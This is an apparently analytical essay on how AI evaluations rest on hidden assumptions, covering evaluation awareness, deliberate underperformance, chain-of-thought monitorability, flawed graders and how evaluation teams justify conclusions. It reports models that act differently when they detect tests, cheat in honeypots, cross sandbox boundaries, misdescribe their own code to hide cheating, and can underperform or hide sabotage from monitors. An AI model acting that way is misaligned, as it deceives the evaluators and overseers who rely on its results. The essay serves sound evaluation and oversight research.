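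How often GPT-5.4 classed transcripts as tests depended heavily on the wording of the question. Li and colleagues showed it transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work. When they asked whether the motivation behind a transcript was practical work or measurement, the model almost never classed the transcripts as tests. When they asked where the transcripts had come from, it classed about nine in ten or more as tests. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a model "knows" that a realistic task is a test.

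Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. But this assumes that the models answered honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers had tested.

Researchers usually check whether models think about testing without being asked by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The rates of evaluation awareness they find have risen quickly. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run at OpenAI. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American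 models in a few months. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expected this to get worse without a change of course.

Such figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, counts even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, told the model grading their transcripts to choose the lower category when unsure.

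Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness that models don't put into words. In all six open-weight models they studied, a probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were generally not the ones on which the model mentioned testing. If the probes really detect awareness, counting remarks about testing in the chain of thought misses most of it.

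There is good reason to doubt that evaluators' assumptions about models hold. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* rewrote prompts to separate their format from their purpose, and found that probes for evaluation awareness respond overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with casual conversations, which differ in much more than their purpose. However, they also found that pushing a model's internal activity in the "test" direction could make it mention testing more often, which is harder to explain if the direction represents only format.

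### Behaving differently because of the test

The paper that describes the experimental training run mainly reports a different result. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users, and the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The drop could mean that the training made the model more honest, or that the model became better at noticing tests and behaved well in them.

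*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being evaluated. The models took fewer covert actions with such thoughts than without them, so Apollo Research and OpenAI could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated accounted for part of the improvement after training. The training clearly reduced covert actions in the tests, but these results do not show how much it would reduce them elsewhere.

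*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar finding by Anthropic. When the company's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention testing more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

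But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that awareness can make a model comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real-world consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. An evaluator therefore can't infer how much a model's behaviour changes, or in which direction, from how often it recognises tests.

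OpenAI has made the most direct comparison between tests and real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models doing long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, contrary to the usual worry that models will behave better when they know they are being tested. The test measured whether models respected warnings, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in comparable situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

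The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and mistakenly wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. But their behaviour depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This makes sense because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

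These figures alone don't show that the guesses caused the behaviour, since cases where the purpose was easy to guess may also have been easier to get right. To test for causation, Hsu and Arnesen gave some agents information about the test. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

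An evaluator who took the test score as an estimate of how often these models respect warnings in real use would have been much too pessimistic. Using the scores to judge which model is better would have worked well, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in production. A large error doesn't change a ranking if it is about the same size for every model, but here the gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong objective. Six models and approximately matched cases are also weak evidence that rankings will hold up in general.

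An assumption can hold for one model and fail for its successor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a test environment that offers a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. Someone who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have had good evidence that telling a model about the test hardly affects how often it cheats, but would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. The author, who did the work in a few days and used one environment, calls it very tentative.

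Companies now publish figures on their own models' evaluation awareness, but these can be hard to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document on capabilities and safety that Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score this high is supposed to mean that the model's internal activity connects awareness of the test to something it chose to do, not just that the model recognised the test. However, cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. A reader who sees that the model behaved well in the audit can't tell how much to discount the result.

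Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Edith had a similar doubt about her model but drew her conclusion anyway.

None of this directly tests the assumption behind Carla's conclusion, because most of these studies examine whether models break rules or obey warnings, not whether they hide abilities. In its 2026 risk report, summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that a model could temporarily do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because somebody instructed it to or by its own choice. It also says that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. These are reasons to give holding back a probability above zero, but they do not supply the prior that the Bayesian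 calculation needs. The 43% figure is not that prior either, because a model's awareness of a test can affect its choice without the model hiding any ability.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Reading the chain of thought looks like an even better check on effort than Ana's retries, because it might show that the model decided to stop early or give a worse answer. The check works only if the written reasoning shows what the model is doing.

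OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had become less true of its newest model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes hide certain kinds of sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the reasoning.

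OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide what it is doing, not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text. But even if Astra never hides anything on its own initiative, the findings matter to an evaluator who argues that a model wasn't holding back because its reasoning shows no sign of it. That argument works only to the extent that holding back would have left a sign, and OpenAI showed that it doesn't have to.

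The same problem affects some of the encouraging results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned. If the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could instead be because Astra writes down less. METR had anticipated this in June. It found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies. It added that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such problems, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

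OpenAI's conclusion rests on Astra's behaviour in tests as well as on flags. Astra did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope, and it took fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Evaluators can often judge such results from what the model did, regardless of what it wrote. But a model might behave better because it recognises the tests. Flags and behavioural tests fail in different ways, which is some reason to trust them more when they agree, but a model that was good at both recognising tests and hiding its reasoning could mislead evaluators on both.

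Evaluators also need to check a model's description of its finished work. In the honeypot tests of Fable 5.2, the automatic grader marked a few runs as cheating. The author read those runs and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the solutions, as the model described them, were not cheating. A closer reading showed that the model's description gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material. An evaluator who accepted the description would have wrongly overruled the grader and concluded that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in these environments.

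### Sound grading and setup

Graders sometimes reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix bugs from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. Evaluators who took a failure to mean that the model could not fix the bug were assuming that the tests would accept any correct fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

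That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The percentage of flawed problems is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems where models did badly. But the flaws were concentrated in those problems, where they would most undermine a conclusion that models cannot do something. If two strong models both failed these problems, an evaluator might have concluded that the problems were beyond current models, when the failures were partly due to faulty tests.

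OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores. Even if the two errors offset each other in a model's total score, many of the individual passes and failures could still be misleading. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The setup around a model can matter as much as the grader. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 99% for the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

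Both scores can be accurate, because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the lower score is the right one for that purpose. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do at all, provided that the extra features helped the model keep track of its work without doing the work for it. An evaluator who had only the standard score and concluded that Astra could not solve more than a third of the environments would have been wrong, even if her grader made no errors and the model was trying throughout.

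### From a score to an ability

The harness is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor, and the wording of questions is another. In a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson treat evaluation as an inference that already assumes some theory of what an ability is. Models' scores can change when questions are reworded slightly, so Jo and Wilson propose methods for estimating ability that take this sensitivity into account. Before using such methods, an evaluator has to decide whether a model has the ability if it answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly. She can't settle this with more testing, which will only show how often it happens.

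People who use evaluations often also want to know whether a model will be useful to them. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

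When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. This was partly because participants left out important details when they described their symptoms. Even when a model suggested the right condition, they did not always pick it out from the other suggestions.

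The models in this study could identify the conditions, but it was wrong to conclude that they would therefore help people identify them. That conclusion assumed that users would give a model the information it needed and make good use of the answer. Nobody could have discovered the error by testing the models alone, however careful the grading. The models were older ones, so the gap between what models can identify alone and what people identify with their help may well be different today. But a higher score on a medical exam would be poor evidence that it has closed.

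### Assuming too much intention

Evaluators who learn about cheating and evaluation awareness may start to see hidden motives everywhere. Researchers at AISI warn against this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to find language, and they read too much into what the animals did. They relied heavily on striking anecdotes and often lacked the controls to rule out simpler explanations. AISI's researchers see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming.

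Evaluators may make assumptions about a model without noticing. A team that calls an action "deception" has assumed that the model represented the truth and meant to mislead someone, although the transcript may show only that it said something false. METR's definition of cheating mostly avoids this problem because it describes what a model did and leaves open what the model wanted.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of description can matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test that gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed digital space), with something useful for the task just outside it. In more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models left the sandbox, tried to, or looked outside it between 21% and 32% of the time, but they rarely misused what they found.

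The models tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about a quarter of cases, but the rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Models that wanted to escape would presumably have kept trying more often than that, so it is more likely that most of them hadn't treated the boundary as a rule. If so, the original result is evidence of poor judgement about permission, and much weaker evidence of a wish to escape. It is still useful, because real users often forget to state rules and an agent that crosses an unstated boundary can do real damage.

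A more suspicious evaluator could reply that the instructions revealed the test, and that the models behaved well because they knew someone was watching. The fall to 2% would be expected under either explanation. To help distinguish them, evaluators could state the same rules in some scenarios that look like tests and in others that closely resemble ordinary work. If the models obeyed equally well in both, suspicion of a test would be a poor explanation of their good behaviour. If they obeyed only in the scenarios that looked like tests, that would be some evidence of hidden intention, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that evaluators should also ask what the models thought each scenario was for.

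## Who must hold the assumption when many people rely on a test

Carla's team wrote the tasks, ran them and drew the conclusion itself. In larger evaluations, different people do these jobs and may never meet. Suppose Farah designs the 100 tasks, Gus runs them on the model and stores the transcripts, and Hana writes a report concluding that the model cannot do the work. Ivo, an official at a regulator, reads the report and lets the developer sell the model. Farah knows that a low score shows inability only if the model was trying, but Hana has never considered whether it was.

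Farah's knowledge is about the test, so she can't tell from it whether this model tried. The evidence on that is in the transcripts, which show the model retrying after errors, but Gus looked at them only to check for software crashes. Together, Farah and Gus have everything that justified Ana's conclusion, but neither of them wrote the report.

### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it. If an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layman has good reason to think so, the layman has good reason to believe the claim, even if he could never understand the evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment that no one person could have done. The paper reporting it had 99 authors, many of whom would not have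 known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Ivo can therefore reasonably believe Hana's report without knowing anything about effort. Hardwig grants that a layman can have good reasons to believe something even when the expert he trusts has none. But a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and adding people to the chain does not add evidence. If ten other agencies cite Hana's report, the case against the model's ability still consists of one set of transcripts.

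Hardwig also sketches how knowledge passes through a network of specialists. Adapted to the test, it would work like this:

1. Farah knows that a model that tries and scores three probably cannot do the work.
2. Gus knows that the model scored three and kept retrying.
3. Hana knows that Farah and Gus know these things, and she puts them together.
4. Ivo knows that Hana knows the conclusion.

The network fails at the third step. Hana took the score from Gus but combined it with her own rule that a model with a low score cannot do the work. Farah would have rejected this rule.

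Farah could have prevented the mistake by writing into the test's instructions that nobody may report "cannot" until the person running the test has checked the transcripts for signs of effort. Hana could then have followed the instruction without understanding it, as a patient follows a doctor's. On Hardwig's view, then, somebody has to know what the test depends on, but that person need not be the report's author, as long as their knowledge controls what the author may conclude.

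Hardwig leaves open who has the knowledge in such a network. Perhaps Ivo knows the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence. Or perhaps only the community knows it, and its members should say "we know" rather than "I know".

### When a team is justified

If a team can know things, we should also be able to say when its beliefs are justified. On the simplest account, a team is justified if enough of its members are. Of the three, only Hana believes the conclusion. Farah has not seen the transcripts and suspends judgement, and Gus has no view about what the score means.

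Counting can also go wrong when everyone agrees. *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief* (Silva, 2017) adapts a case from Jennifer Lackey in which three detectives investigate whether someone stole a painting. Each has strong evidence against a different suspect, so each justifiably concludes that there was a theft. They share only this conclusion. If they had shared their evidence, it would have cancelled out, because each detective's evidence suggests that the other two are wrong. Lackey and Silva both deny that the team is justified in believing there was a theft.

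Evaluators could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose one reviewer concludes from her share of the transcripts that the model can plan but not write code, and another concludes from his that it can write code but not plan. Both sign a report saying that the model cannot do the work. Together, the transcripts show that the model can do both but does neither consistently. Had the reviewers compared them, they might have wondered whether the model was trying its hardest.

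Other philosophers think that a team's reasons are whatever its members jointly accept as the team's reasons. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* attributes versions of this view to Frederick Schmitt and Raul Hakli. The view fits juries, which may have to disregard hearsay that every juror has heard. An evaluation team could similarly have good reason to agree beforehand to judge the model by its score alone, so that nobody can later explain away a result they dislike. But then neither the retries in Gus's transcripts nor any signs that the model gave up would be among the team's reasons.

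Lackey objects that this lets groups choose what they are justified in believing. In one of her examples, everyone relevant at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking is dangerous, but for financial reasons they refuse to accept this as grounds for the company to print warnings. Schwengerer replies that a group's justification is also limited by the evidence it ought to have, which depends partly on what its members know. This reply gives the right verdict on Philip Morris, but it relies on the members' private evidence, which joint acceptance was supposed to make irrelevant. Schwengerer concedes that the result may be too close to Lackey's account for some defenders of joint acceptance.

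Lackey's account has two conditions, which Silva quotes in full. In simpler terms, a group justifiably believes something if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members, those with a say in what the group believes, justifiably believe it, and their grounds are coherent when added together, and
2. if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require, no further evidence would emerge that left the belief insufficiently probable.

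The second condition explains well what can go wrong in Hana's team. If Gus's transcripts had shown the model stopping after one attempt, full disclosure would have undermined the conclusion, so the team would have been unjustified even though nobody had noticed a problem. If Gus had kept no transcripts, Farah could have contributed only her knowledge of what the test depends on. On the earlier figures, sharing that knowledge would lower the team's confidence in "cannot" from 98% to 84%. Whether this drop defeats the conclusion depends on how probable the conclusion has to be.

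In the original case, the model did retry and disclosure would have helped the team, so Hana's conclusion passes the second condition. It may fail the first, because only she believes it and a conservative would say that she lacks support. Silva rejects the first condition, arguing that a group can respond well to evidence even when its members respond badly to it. He requires instead that a group have sufficient evidence, no defeating evidence among enough of its operative members, and a responsible way of basing its belief on the evidence. Hana's team does not clearly do better on this account, since it based its conclusion on the score and never used the retries.

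On both accounts, then, evidence that one member has overlooked can count against a team's conclusion. Some accounts of group knowledge may be unable to explain this kind of loss. Carter argues that one widely held account, combined with orthodox assumptions about groups, can't make sense of either the doubts a group has or the doubts it ought to have.

None of these accounts covers Farah if she isn't part of the team. Evaluators often use tests designed by people outside their team, perhaps years earlier. The team then doesn't have the designer's knowledge as evidence. At most, that knowledge is evidence the team should have looked for, and they can find it only if the designer wrote it down.

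### The demand that developers declare their assumptions

Researchers had already asked for better documentation of AI systems. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed more specifically that when regulation relies on evaluations, it should require developers to list the assumptions behind those evaluations and justify each one.

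Barnett and Thiergart begin with how developers test existing models for dangerous abilities. Developers identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't do them, the developers infer that it is probably safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart find three main assumptions in this procedure, and they think each is easier to justify for misuse by people than for harm that an AI system causes on its own.

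| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by an AI system acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive threat modelling: testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, if testers can find every route that malicious people could find | Much harder, because the system may notice routes that people miss |
| Valid proxy tasks: a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how, because the system may succeed in a way that does not need the tested skill |
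| Adequate elicitation: testers got the model to show what it can do | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have more access than the public | Unclear how, because testers must get close to the model's true limit |

The assumption that the model was trying belongs in the last row. To rule out misuse, testers need only get more out of the model than malicious users could. They can do this by retraining the model or testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. When testers want to rule out harm by the model itself, they have no malicious users to outdo, and the model could defeat the test by deliberately underperforming.

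Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind forecasts about future models. For example, developers who plan to stop when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability assume that these signs will appear well before the ability does. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet justify this assumption robustly, because nobody can predict how large the gap will be or whether there will be one.

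Under their rule, developers should publish their assumptions and justifications, where this is safe, and outside experts should review them. Development should stop if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer does not list its assumptions or cannot justify them. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would draw no conclusions from them about abilities beyond the test. In effect, they are conservatives about evaluation, so neither Carla's lack of doubt nor Ben's hunch would satisfy them.

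The second part of the rule is much more demanding than the first. Given Barnett and Thiergart's view of the third column, it would stop work on any high-risk system whose developer relies on tests to show that the system could not cause harm by itself. One could object that an unjustified assumption is not evidence of danger. They put the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable if a mistake could be catastrophic. A regulator who disagrees could still require developers to publish the list.

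### What later reporting tools include

Later work has taken up the proposal in *Declare and Justify* to list assumptions rather than its proposal to halt development. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and counted seven that require or recommend that evaluators report assumptions. These include the European Union's rules, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the policies of Anthropic and Microsoft. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. These figures do not measure the influence of *Declare and Justify*, because some of the documents, including NIST's, predate it.

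Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports and found that 18 discussed limitations and 12 addressed assumptions. They rated none of the 12 as comprehensive on assumptions. As a remedy, they propose the audit card, a checklist that can accompany a report or form part of it.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose an evaluation card that focuses on the inference from a score to an ability. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives more general guidance in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of an international network of government testing bodies.

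| What a reader may want to know | Evaluation card | Audit card | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a higher score mean? | First field | Part of the method | Part of the method |
| What could shift the score? | Field for sources of systematic variation | Part of the method and of the testers' access | Model version, settings and sources of error |
| How uncertain is the result? | Checks under other theories of ability | Limitations | Confidence intervals and limitations |
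| Who ran the test, and what are their interests? | No field | Expertise, selection and payment | Conflicts of interest |
| What access and resources did testers have? | No field | Separate field | Not among the minimum items |
| What did testers assume? | Spread across the fields | Separate heading for the whole audit | No separate item |

Hana could follow the Canadian guidance carefully and never mention whether the model tried its best. The guidance recommends a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. This kind of interval describes how the score might vary with similar questions, but it doesn't show whether the model was holding back.

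The evaluation card comes closer, because it makes evaluators decide which influences on the score they can treat as noise. Jo and Wilson point out that most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The theory assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. If a model that could complete 60 tasks holds back and completes three, the error is −57, and repeating the test will not average it away. Jo and Wilson add separate terms for systematic influences such as wording, settings and context. An evaluator could add one for holding back, but only if she had thought of that possibility.

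Only the audit card has a heading that would prompt Hana to ask directly what she had assumed. It also has a place for obsolescence criteria, which are changes, such as further training, that would make a result out of date. None of the 20 reports stated any. This omission matters because assumptions about effort and awareness can hold for one model and fail for its successor, as they did with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

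### Assumptions and doubts in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power have long written them, and AI developers have begun to do so. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, has different symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. The assumption symbol marks a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. To support it, the author has to turn it into a claim and attach evidence.

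This distinction would have helped Hana. The diagram shows a reviewer whether "the model was trying" is an assumption, which the argument doesn't support further, or a claim, in which case the reviewer can look for the supporting evidence.

Some safety cases also record doubts. In a method called eliminative argumentation, which draws on Pollock's work on defeaters, the author lists reasons why the argument might fail and then tries to eliminate them. For the 100 tasks, part of the record might read:

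- **Claim:** The model cannot do the work.
- **Evidence:** It completed three of 100 tasks.
- **Doubt:** It may have been holding back.
- **Answer:** It retried after errors.
- **Remaining doubt:** A model could retry and still hold back.

An ordinary list of assumptions would stop at "the model was trying". The longer record also includes the author's reasons for believing this and the weak points in her answer. Farah could add the doubt, Gus could answer it, and Ivo could see that one doubt remains, even though none of them has the whole argument in mind.

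### Two system cards from 2026

Developers could state and support such assumptions in their system cards. The figures on evaluation awareness in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 cast doubt on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. But because of the gap that cheema complained about, readers can't tell whether the assumption is false enough to matter.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is more useful in how it handles the assumption that monitors can follow a model's written reasoning, because OpenAI tested the assumption, reported that it had become less safe to make, and explained the limits of its evidence. Readers still have to work out which favourable findings about Astra depend on the monitors. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would require OpenAI to show that the assumption was good enough to support those findings.

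### Does a list of assumptions help?

Writing an assumption down does not justify it. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) discuss research that tries to predict people's character from photographs of their faces. Such research assumes that appearance reveals character, and stating this openly would not make it better supported. Olteanu and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions so that others can challenge them, but accept that this may not settle whether the assumptions are sound.

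Stating an assumption can still improve a report by weakening what it claims. Hana's score supports the claim that if the model was trying, it probably cannot do the work. But experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, so Ivo may see only "cannot" in the summary and miss the condition.

No list can be complete, either. Barnett and Thiergart say theirs is not exhaustive, and an evaluator cannot list an assumption that has never occurred to her. But she can use someone else's list. If Hana had found "adequate elicitation" on a form, she would have had to ask Gus about it. Standard lists are most useful for passing on what designers and earlier teams learned to people who never met them. They help much less with assumptions that nobody has considered.

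A long list may also mislead readers by looking like careful work. Staufer and colleagues scored reports on how thoroughly they disclosed things, not on the quality of the evaluations, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. They also warn that the extra work may burden small organisations. The AAIMES Network adds that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. Some developers may object that they use benchmarks only to check quickly whether a change has helped, which doesn't require a theory of ability. Jo and Wilson consider such benchmarks legitimate but say they still involve assumptions, which matter once somebody uses the scores for another purpose, as Ivo did.

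An evaluator can keep the list short by including only assumptions whose failure would reverse the conclusion. If she concludes that "the model cannot do the work", the list should include the assumptions that the model tried and that its tools worked. She can leave off the assumption that no answers leaked, because it matters only for successes. She can also leave off the exact success rate, since the team would draw the same conclusion at 1% or 8%. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why each conclusion needs its own list. How METR treated cheating greatly changed the model's time horizon but mattered far less to the conclusion about automated AI research. Deliberate underperformance could have overturned that conclusion.

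Hana should also ask which assumptions could fail together, and list them if their joint failure would reverse her conclusion. Suppose she has two tests, and either would be enough to support the conclusion. If she considers one assumption at a time, she can leave the model's effort on each test off her list, because the conclusion would survive if the model had held back on only one of them. But a model that holds back on one test may well hold back on both.
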